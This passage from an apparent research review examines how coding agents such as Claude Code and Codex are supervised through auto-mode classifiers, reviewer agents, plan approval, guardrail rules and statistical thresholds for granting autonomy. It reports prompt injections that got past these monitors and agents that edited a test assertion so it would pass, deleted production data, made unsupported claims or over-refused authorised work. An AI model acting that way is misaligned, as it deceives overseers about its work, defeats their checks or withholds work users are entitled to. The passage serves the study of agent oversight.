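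Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked in the experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate from March suggests that auto mode didn't get its score this way, although that rate comes from an earlier version and different work.

Even so, the gap is very large. If developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%. The experiment is good evidence that routine prompts give little protection. It doesn't show that the classifier is better than a person who investigates a command, because few of the testers seem to have done that.

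### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

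Auto mode was still optional in these sessions, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or doing safer work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions and 63 cases of serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

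Part of the difference may also come from the permission rules. A user in manual mode with a rule that allows every Python command never gets a prompt for one, while auto mode suspends that rule. So auto mode could do better because it checks more actions, not because it judges them better than a person would.

Tests with deliberate attacks give a mixed picture. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models had no permission checks at all, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to stop. That August, a security blog got past auto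 mode with a web page that the user had merely asked Claude to summarise, according to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. The testers in the experiment caught few dangerous commands while answering one prompt after another, but somebody overseeing a single deployment has time to check what each command will affect. A team can keep such reviews rare by adding a rule that forces a prompt for a few commands, such as deployments, and leaving the rest to auto mode. Fewer prompts aren't enough to make reviews reliable, though, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

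### Codex's reviewer

Codex relies more on its sandbox, where most of the agent's actions run without review. When the agent needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, such as reach the network, it asks for permission. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent answers in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this mode doesn't change the sandbox or its limits.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results at OpenAI with a typical set of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, who would have to answer all 720 requests without the reviewer.

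In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Claude Code's 83% was measured on real overeager actions, so the two figures aren't comparable. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex. Its prompt injections succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with neither sandbox nor reviewer, and in 5.83% with Auto-review. Those attacks were developed against a Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

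Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving commands, and it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. An agent hiding its intentions could do harm there, or make a dangerous request look routine.

### When the user doesn't state the limits

An independent test found much higher miss rates for both products. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. For each task, an answer key specified what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions that its agent proposed, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often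 than permitted ones.

These rates are so high mainly because the tasks omit the limits on what the agent may do. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result.

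The test is partly unfair, because a checker can't enforce a rule it wasn't given. But Claude Code's policy does cover vague requests. It treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, so a classifier that applied the policy strictly would have blocked more of these actions. Approving them is a similar mistake to treating "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits on what the agent could do. For example, the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user alex and to one component. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence.

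| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the sentence | Permitted actions blocked, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions in both tests. It approved 13 (54%) in the first and 16 (67%) in this one, so its verdict on an ambiguous action depends partly on chance.

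The sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, but a user who writes down whose files the agent may delete is likely to prevent more harm than one who waits to be asked about each deletion.

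Checking actions with a stronger model didn't reliably help. Codex's reviewer approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much tool results help a classifier, by having nine models judge the recorded actions under a common procedure. Even with the limits stated, the models approved 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. When the models also received the earlier tool results, which showed who owned each job, they approved 4%. The models' input contained no prompt injections, so the tests show the benefit of tool results but not the risk that led Anthropic to remove them.

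Codex's reviewer reads tool results, but it can approve actions that it considers poorly authorised. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

### Writing clearer rules for the classifier

The wording of the classifier's policy also matters. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that answer each question with a probability instead of text. The models checked 2,643 synthetic tool calls against rules, including one on permanently deleting data. Each rule was either a one-sentence definition or the same definition with examples of what it did and didn't cover.

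Given only a short definition, a model has to decide for itself whether a trial run of a deletion, moving a file to the trash, or a note that quotes a deletion command counts as a hazard. When examples and counterexamples were added, all 23 models in the main comparison caught more hazards, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. The share of hazards Jev 1.14 caught rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

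Small error rates add up when a classifier applies many rules to every action. With the short definitions, Jev wrongly matched a rule in about 2.5% of checks. If those errors were independent, 23 rules would interrupt 44% of harmless actions. The actual share was lower because errors often fell on the same action, but it would still have been too high for daily use.

The strongest models did just as well when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions. The examples therefore seem to help by making the limits clear rather than by giving the model words to match.

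Beno is building a product of this kind, and the test favours the longer rules. The correct answers followed the same detailed boundaries the examples spelled out, so a model with only the short definition could lose points for a reasonable interpretation. Yang and colleagues' test has the same bias. Still, both studies show that a classifier applies a limit much better when somebody has written it down, and that this can reduce misses and false alarms together, which a stricter setting usually can't.

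### Approving a plan instead of each action

A user can also approve the agent's plan and then let the agent work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan but makes no edits until the user accepts it. The user can ask for a revised plan, or accept the plan and either switch to auto mode or approve each edit.

Plans get more attention than single commands, but developers don't always read them closely either. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had skipped a section that would have saved half an hour during deployment if they had read it.

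Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a VS Code extension, to make a coding agent's plans easier to question. It shows the agent's assumptions, evidence and decisions, along with what the agent will leave out and how it will test the result. The developer can comment on any part and send the plan back.

Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising the plans took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. With Waypoint, the developers made more requests about tests and evidence (20 versus six) and more corrections to what the software should do (15 versus seven). They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they scored no better on a short comprehension quiz, so Waypoint may have raised their confidence more than their understanding.

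Agents then carried out all 32 plans. Felder and colleagues traced 51 of the developers' requests that were in the accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 without it. Six of the seven requests they ignored without Waypoint concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages. The comparison is rough because the requests came from only 18 planning sessions and differed between the two groups.

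Every implementation passed all the tests for the required features, including 16 that agents wrote without a plan. For tasks of this size, planning made no difference that those tests could detect. But one implementation passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. A developer could find the omission by comparing the work with the plan.

A plan also can't cover problems that arise later. The agent that tried to publish an internal report did so only after its upload failed, and no plan would have listed that step. A developer who approves a plan and then leaves the agent to work still needs a classifier or an enforced limit for actions that weren't in the plan.

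## Turning logged failures into guardrails

Some failures get past every rule, prompt and classifier a team has set up. If the harness has logged them, the team can use them to write better guardrails.

### From a failure to a rule

The work follows a cycle:

1. Find a failure in the action log, starting from a user's complaint, a monitor's flag or a code review.
2. Establish what the agent did, what it had been told and why the result was wrong.
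3. Write the narrowest rule that would have prevented the failure.
4. Choose between written advice and an enforced limit.
5. Test the rule on tasks that played no part in writing it.
6. Retire the rule when agents no longer need it.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team that turns code-review comments into rules. When the team accepts a criticism of an agent's code, the engineer who received it decides whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the engineer writes a rule and records its scope, its reason and the comment that prompted it.

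Rules that are too broad can conflict with each other. One of the team's rules required the agent to close every resource of a certain type after use. Another forbade it to close network clients from a shared factory, but those clients were also resources of that type. The team resolved the conflict by narrowing the first rule.

A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than the original mistake. One of the team's rules came from a check that joined three negative conditions with "or" when it needed "and". The rule, as the paper summarises it, now requires "and". That is correct for a check that should reject any colour except red, blue and green, because "or" would reject every colour, including those three. But a sign-up form that should reject anyone without a name, an email address or a password needs "or". An agent that applied the rule there would accept people who had left out two of the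 three. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a misleading lesson stays in the harness and causes errors in later tasks.

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty report that nine kinds of error never recurred in 74 "session-exposures" after the team wrote rules against them. That total counts, for each error, every session after its rule was written, whether or not the agent had any occasion to make the mistake. There were only 11 sessions, only four of them for generating code, and no comparison without the rules, so this is weak evidence that the rules worked.

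### How AgentGuard derives a rule

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) automates the diagnosis and the rule-writing. In its worked example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in the source code without changing the tests. The agent instead edits the failing test's assertion, the line that states the expected result.

AgentGuard starts from a trace, which pairs each user instruction with the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Reviewers have already marked one improper action in each trace. AgentGuard examines that action and what came before and after it, then produces a "grounded finding" with five parts:

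- **Context:** the instruction and the failed test.
- **Action:** the change to the assertion.
- **Outcome:** a weaker test, with the bug still in the source code.
- **Support:** the instruction, the test output and the record of changes to the file.
- **Stage:** changing the project and validating the work.

The finding counts only if the trace contains direct evidence of the action and its outcome. AgentGuard then converts the finding into a rule, which also has five parts.

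| Part of the rule | Where it comes from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| When | The context | The task requires a source-code fix and a test exposes the bug |
| Do not | The action | Change the assertion to get past the failure |
| Unless | Anything in the task that would permit the action | The task explicitly requires correcting the test |
| Instead | The smallest alternative that avoids the outcome | Fix the implementation and rerun the test |
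| Apply at | The stage | Project modification and validation |

The exception matters because many tasks, including Dhuri's, call for new tests, and a flat ban on editing test files would block that work.

Next, AgentGuard merges overlapping rules. It combines two rules if they ban the same action at the same stage, under compatible conditions, and offer the same alternative. It absorbs a specific rule into a general one only if the merge blocks no additional legitimate work, and it keeps the specific rule's exceptions. Rules that require different responses stay separate or get more precise conditions.

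AgentGuard sorts the rules into five groups by type of action, and the agent picks a group before it uses a tool, so it doesn't load every rule for every task. In the example, it would pick the group for project changes and load the rule about tests if it considered editing the assertion. Claude Code has a simpler feature, described in Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, that ties a rule to certain file paths and loads it only when Claude reads matching files. AgentGuard's method can cover rules that don't belong to any one folder, but it depends on the model correctly classifying the work it is doing.

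### What AgentGuard changed

Dai and Wang started with 642 recorded failures on 382 tasks from an earlier project called ABTest. They derived 15 guardrails from 461 traces on 282 of the tasks and set aside the other 100 tasks for testing.

Each task had several steps, one of which contained a planted problem: an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each test task three times with the guardrails and three times without them, 600 runs in total. Three people reviewed every run.

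| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal execution, such as exceeding the task, damaging the project or making an unsupported claim | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that.

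Over-refusal means refusing, skipping or abandoning work that is still authorised, possible and safe. Suppose an agent's task is to run a tool that doesn't exist and then update a help page. It should report the missing tool and still update the page. Skipping the update would be over-refusal.

The headline figure overstates the practical benefit because of over-refusal. The guardrails produced 127 more runs without abnormal behaviour, but only 40 more fully successful ones. In the remaining 87 additional runs, the agent did nothing improper but still mishandled the planted problem or left legitimate work undone. The guardrails may still be worthwhile for a team worried about damage.

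The experiment has several other limits. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the rules would have less to prevent. All the tasks used one project, the Python library Click. The reviewers could tell which runs had the guardrails. The agent without guardrails received no extra text, so a single sentence telling it to stop and ask when something is missing might have worked nearly as well as the guardrails. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, random rules worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

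The planted problems also make caution look more valuable than it would be in ordinary work. Suppose only 20 of a team's 1,000 tasks contain such a problem. At the measured rates, the guardrails would prevent about eight abnormal runs. If they also caused over-refusal in 2% of the other 980 tasks, the team would lose legitimate work in about 20 of them. Dai and Wang didn't test tasks without a planted problem, so the actual rate of over-refusal is unknown.

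### Moving a rule from prose into code

AgentGuard's rules are advice to the model and can't block anything, and 80 of the 300 guarded runs still contained abnormal behaviour. A hook could enforce the test-editing rule by blocking every change to a test file, but it would also block legitimate edits. A better way to enforce the rule would be to run the original tests on the new code before anyone merges it. The agent could then edit tests freely but couldn't use a weakened test to get a broken fix accepted.

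Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI describes a team that used Codex to write its entire product, about a million lines of code. The engineers usually start by documenting what they learn from review comments and bugs, though they sometimes build it directly into their tools. When the documentation falls short, they turn the rule into a check whose error messages include instructions for fixing the problem.

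The right kind of check depends on where a violation would appear. Besides checking commands, Sharma's ContextCov parses source code to find forbidden patterns and maps the links between modules to find forbidden dependencies. It leaves questions of judgment to a language model. When the rules file changes, ContextCov regenerates only the checks for the rules that changed, which makes an old check less likely to remain after its rule is gone.

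### Testing a new guardrail

A rule that prevents the failure it came from may do nothing for other tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, had agents revise their harness after studying their own attempts at 45 command-line tasks. They used ten more tasks to choose the best version and tested it on another 34. Averaged over three models, the success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. This result is a good reason not to judge a rule by the cases that inspired it, although the test measured completed tasks and might have missed improvements in how the agents behaved.

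Unseen tasks can still be too similar to the old ones. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that a shortcut that relies on a regularity in a benchmark's format will also work on unseen tasks that share that format. AgentGuard's test tasks came from the same source as its training tasks and had the same structure, with one planted problem each. A team should therefore also test a new rule on ordinary sessions from its own work.

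Older tasks need retesting as well, because a new check can make the agent fail tasks it used to solve. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026), software tuned an agent's harness first for fixing bugs and then for building features. The agent solved 94% of 50 bug-fixing tasks after the first stage, but 32% of the same tasks after five more rounds of tuning for features.

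Across all the combinations tried, 87.1% of the tasks that went from pass to fail involved checks, constraints or reminders suited to only one kind of work. One harness acquired a check that blocked a submission if a newly written test passed on the original code. This makes sense when the task is to write a test that reproduces a bug, but it can get in the way of other work. A condition like AgentGuard's "When" would have limited the check to bug-reproducing tests. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) proposes accepting a change to the harness only if it preserves earlier behaviour.

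### A ledger of 118 failures

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) examines what happens to rules after someone adds them. It covers six weeks in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own repository, a collection of notes and small scripts for job applications, language study and personal deadlines. Three agent tools edited it daily. The policy there was to record every repeatable failure with its fix, and the resulting ledger has 118 entries.

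| Type of failure | Total | Recurred | Did not recur | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Failure of the agent software or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Synchronisation problem | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
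| Other, including crashes and malformed output | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| All | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Failures recurred in 39 of the 47 cases with a known outcome, but this doesn't mean 83% of fixes failed. A recurrence counted as soon as it happened, while "did not recur" required at least seven days without one. Of the unknown cases, 53 came too late to be observed for that long. Any later failure of the same kind also counted as a recurrence, so a newly outdated sentence counted even if the old one stayed fixed. In 57 cases, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had only corrected the affected document, without adding a rule or check.

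### Documentation drift

Stale documentation, or drift, was the largest category in the ledger, although 35 of the 48 drift entries came from two audits on a single day. Without that day, drift would account for 13 of 83 failures.

Drift kept returning in new forms, and each check stopped only the pattern it was written for. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together, and then outdated counts of skills and scripts appeared. After a check for those counts was added, references to renamed scripts appeared.

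A language model can search for drift more broadly. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this on a copy of the repository with 47 known stale statements and 20 planted errors. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 49.6% of the 47 stale statements on average, and three audits together found 63.8%. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12 statements.

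The true figure may be lower than "about half", because an earlier audit by a language model supplied 22 of the 47 known statements, so the list is biased towards errors that such models can find. The planted errors were easier, and Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of them, so a team that tested its audit only with planted errors would trust it too much.

Audits are most useful for statements that no program can check. An automatic check before each commit takes less effort and is more reliable for things like a file count or a path that should exist. Lopopolo's team uses both, with automatic checks on the documentation and a recurring agent that looks for outdated passages and proposes corrections.

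### Replaying old failures

To find out whether old fixes were still needed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five failures. Each replay used two copies of the repository from just before the fix, with the fix added to one of them. Both copies had the same neutral commit message, so the history didn't show which copy had the fix. Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

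| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts after adding a skill | Check before commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Check before commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding uncommitted notes with a hard reset | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
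| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

Seven of the 30 runs were declined because another rule told agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. The copies contained old deadlines, but the agent read the current date, so those deadlines looked imminent. Even a sensible guardrail can block legitimate work in a situation its author didn't foresee.

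The three rows of zeros are weaker evidence than they appear for the title's claim that lessons outlive their failures. In the cover-letter test, both copies included a written ban on the dash, so the agent may have been obeying it. In the hard-reset test, the agent never attempted the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block. Only the test about reversed decisions removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was for.

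Three clean runs are also compatible with a high failure rate. An agent that still makes a mistake in one session out of five will avoid it in three straight sessions about half the time. After three clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 63%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean runs. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 59 would have cost about $7.

The result for outdated counts is more suggestive, because the failure occurred every time without the check and never with it, but with so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The original failures happened with other models, mainly versions of Claude Opus, so the clean runs don't prove that newer models no longer make these mistakes. The reconstructed tasks may have lacked whatever triggered the failures.

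This repository shows that a rule can lose its purpose without anyone noticing, and that a replay is an easy way to look for such rules. But it is one person's repository, and the same person wrote the fixes, chose the replays and settled disagreements over the labels, so it can't show how common any of this is elsewhere.

### The cost of accumulated rules

Guardrails also cause failures. A hook in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, but missed a hard reset written with an extra option. A background job meant to keep copies up to date set aside and restored unsaved edits 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts while agents were working. When an agent removed a personal identifier from a file, it wrote the identifier into the log entry about the removal.

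Rule text also tends to grow. The repository's main rules file went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then capped its size, but rules moved into other files. The total peaked at 17,366 words, fell to 11,877 after a manual clean-up and had grown back to 15,122 by the end. Lopopolo's team also found that its one large AGENTS.md became a "graveyard of stale rules".

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its lifetime. Wholesale rewrites removed about two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared, but the files then started growing again. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction and are afraid to remove it.

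A practical way to find unnecessary rules is to remove one, restore it only if something breaks, and then test the next rule against the resulting file. If every rule were restored before the next test, two rules that prevent the same failure would both look unnecessary, and the failure would return if both were then deleted. Removing rules one at a time takes one round of tests per rule, whereas testing every combination is impossible because the median file has 39 instructions and therefore about 550 billion subsets. This method may not find the smallest set of rules that works, but it won't discard both members of a redundant pair unless the tests miss the failure.

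Recording why a guardrail was added makes it easier to decide whether to keep it. In Chakrabarti's simulations, a model built up instructions for short writing tasks by learning which requirements earlier attempts had failed. After 51 rounds, the instruction sets were about three times the necessary size when the model kept no reasons, and 1.4% larger than necessary when it did. Both versions met the hidden requirements equally often.

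Chakrabarti also tried this on rules files from 11 real repositories, using reasons that a model had reconstructed from their history. An agent with these reasons removed 17.1% of the instructions, compared with 6.0% for an agent without them. Later work met 44.2% of the requirements with the reasons and 37.6% without. Language models did the judging and there was only one trial, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

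### When to re-test and retire a rule

The most obvious time to re-test guardrails is when the model changes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One of the removed instructions was to write no code comments by default. Its replacement is to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

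These evaluations don't show whether every removed instruction was safe to remove. According to Anthropic, some of the old instructions were meant to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and a test of coding ability would rarely detect a small increase in those.

An engineer at Anthropic first tried to simplify a harness for long tasks by making radical cuts. Performance fell, and the engineer could not easily tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness no longer needed to divide the work into short stages, but it still needed a separate planner. Using a second model to check the results was worth the cost only on the hardest work.

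A team should also re-test a rule when the code it describes changes, when it conflicts with another rule, or when it blocks legitimate work. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code suggests asking of each line in a rules file whether removing it would cause mistakes. If the team has kept the task that triggered the original failure, it can find out by replaying that task without the rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording the model version that made the rule necessary and a date for the next test. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's records include each rule's origin and the date someone added it, but not the model version or a date for the next test.

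Rules against rare and serious failures need a stricter standard for removal. If an agent would run a destructive command once in 1,000 sessions, 59 replays would probably all be clean even though the danger remained. Chakrabarti advises keeping safety rules out of any automatic pruning and having a person approve other deletions. A hook that blocks hard resets adds nothing to the model's instructions and takes little upkeep, so a team can leave it in place for years after it last blocked anything, as long as it doesn't block legitimate work.

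## How much evidence justifies more autonomy

Letting an agent work unchecked is like dropping a rule against a rare failure, because both decisions mean judging the risk of failures nobody has seen from a run of clean results. Developers mostly seem to decide by feel.

### How autonomy grows with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let every action run without approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the agent's work between a message from the user and its next stop.)

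The longest turns also got longer. In late September 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January that threshold had passed 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. That may be right, but some of the extra interruptions follow from the change of method, because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

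Habit could explain the rise in automatic approval equally well. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, and a user who got tired of the prompts could turn them off without having learned anything about the agent's reliability.

Selection is a third possibility. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start, and people who had bad experiences may have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

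Anthropic's data on its own staff offer some evidence that the extra autonomy was justified. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are unusual users.

Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is a weak argument for leaving the model unsupervised, because about half of those tasks would fail and someone would still have to find out which ones.

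### Approval and habit in code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

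In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller either.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. However, reviewers usually comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study didn't measure the code's quality. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

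*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, examined the wording of comments for signs that reviewers were becoming less careful. It found no steady decline in any of four measures, including technical detail and whether a comment asked for something. Average comment length went from 17.6 words to 17.5. This counts a little against habituation, although a reviewer who approves without reading leaves no comment to measure.

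Neither Anthropic's usage data nor these reviews record how often the approved work later failed. Without that information, nobody can tell whether people's trust rose faster than the agents' reliability.

### What developers want first

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September and asked what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% mentioned seeing what the agent was doing and why, 34% mentioned limits such as permissions and approval checkpoints, and 19% mentioned being able to contain or undo mistakes. In response to a separate question, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

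The developers' reported habits are less strict than what they said they wanted. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards.

The amount of autonomy also depended much more on the developer than on the work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. Most of the rest is unexplained, and may include individual developers' choices about particular activities. Developers don't agree on which activities deserve more autonomy, even though agents' success rates vary considerably by type of task.

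### Learning when to ask

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, present an experimental coding agent of that name that learns from its user when to ask for approval. Each proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Hedwig checks fixed rules, such as a ban on editing a certain folder.
2. A small statistical model scores the action from 0 to 1, using 13 features. They include the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions.
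3. Above 0.90, the action runs silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it runs but appears in a summary for later inspection. Below 0.20, Hedwig asks the user.

Each approval or refusal adjusts the scoring. The user can also withdraw trust from one kind of change without resetting the rest.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes with two simulated developers. For the cautious developer, a language model judged that four changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, given written instructions from the same developer, asked about two. For the permissive developer, no questions were necessary, but Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. Hedwig started with 20 simulated decisions, replayed three times, and each condition was run only once, so the study is more a demonstration than a test.

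A deeper problem is that Hedwig learns what the user approves, not what turned out well. If the user approves actions by reflex, Hedwig will learn to stop asking. Its scoring also doesn't yet consider whether an action can be undone. In one of the paper's examples, five approvals on a file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file again, but even five successes would be very little evidence.

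### What a clean record supports

Suppose an agent fails at a task with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be more than 95%. So 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

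| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 runs, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Almost certain |
| 59 | 5% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this bound to criticise the rule of thumb that ten clean approvals justify giving an agent more autonomy. Both work for Pheo, which makes a permission gate for agents. Ten clean runs could come from a flawless agent or from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not a prediction of how often the agent will fail. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance that the eleventh action fails is 1/12, or 8.3%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, likewise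 calls for a few hundred runs per condition before anyone claims that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

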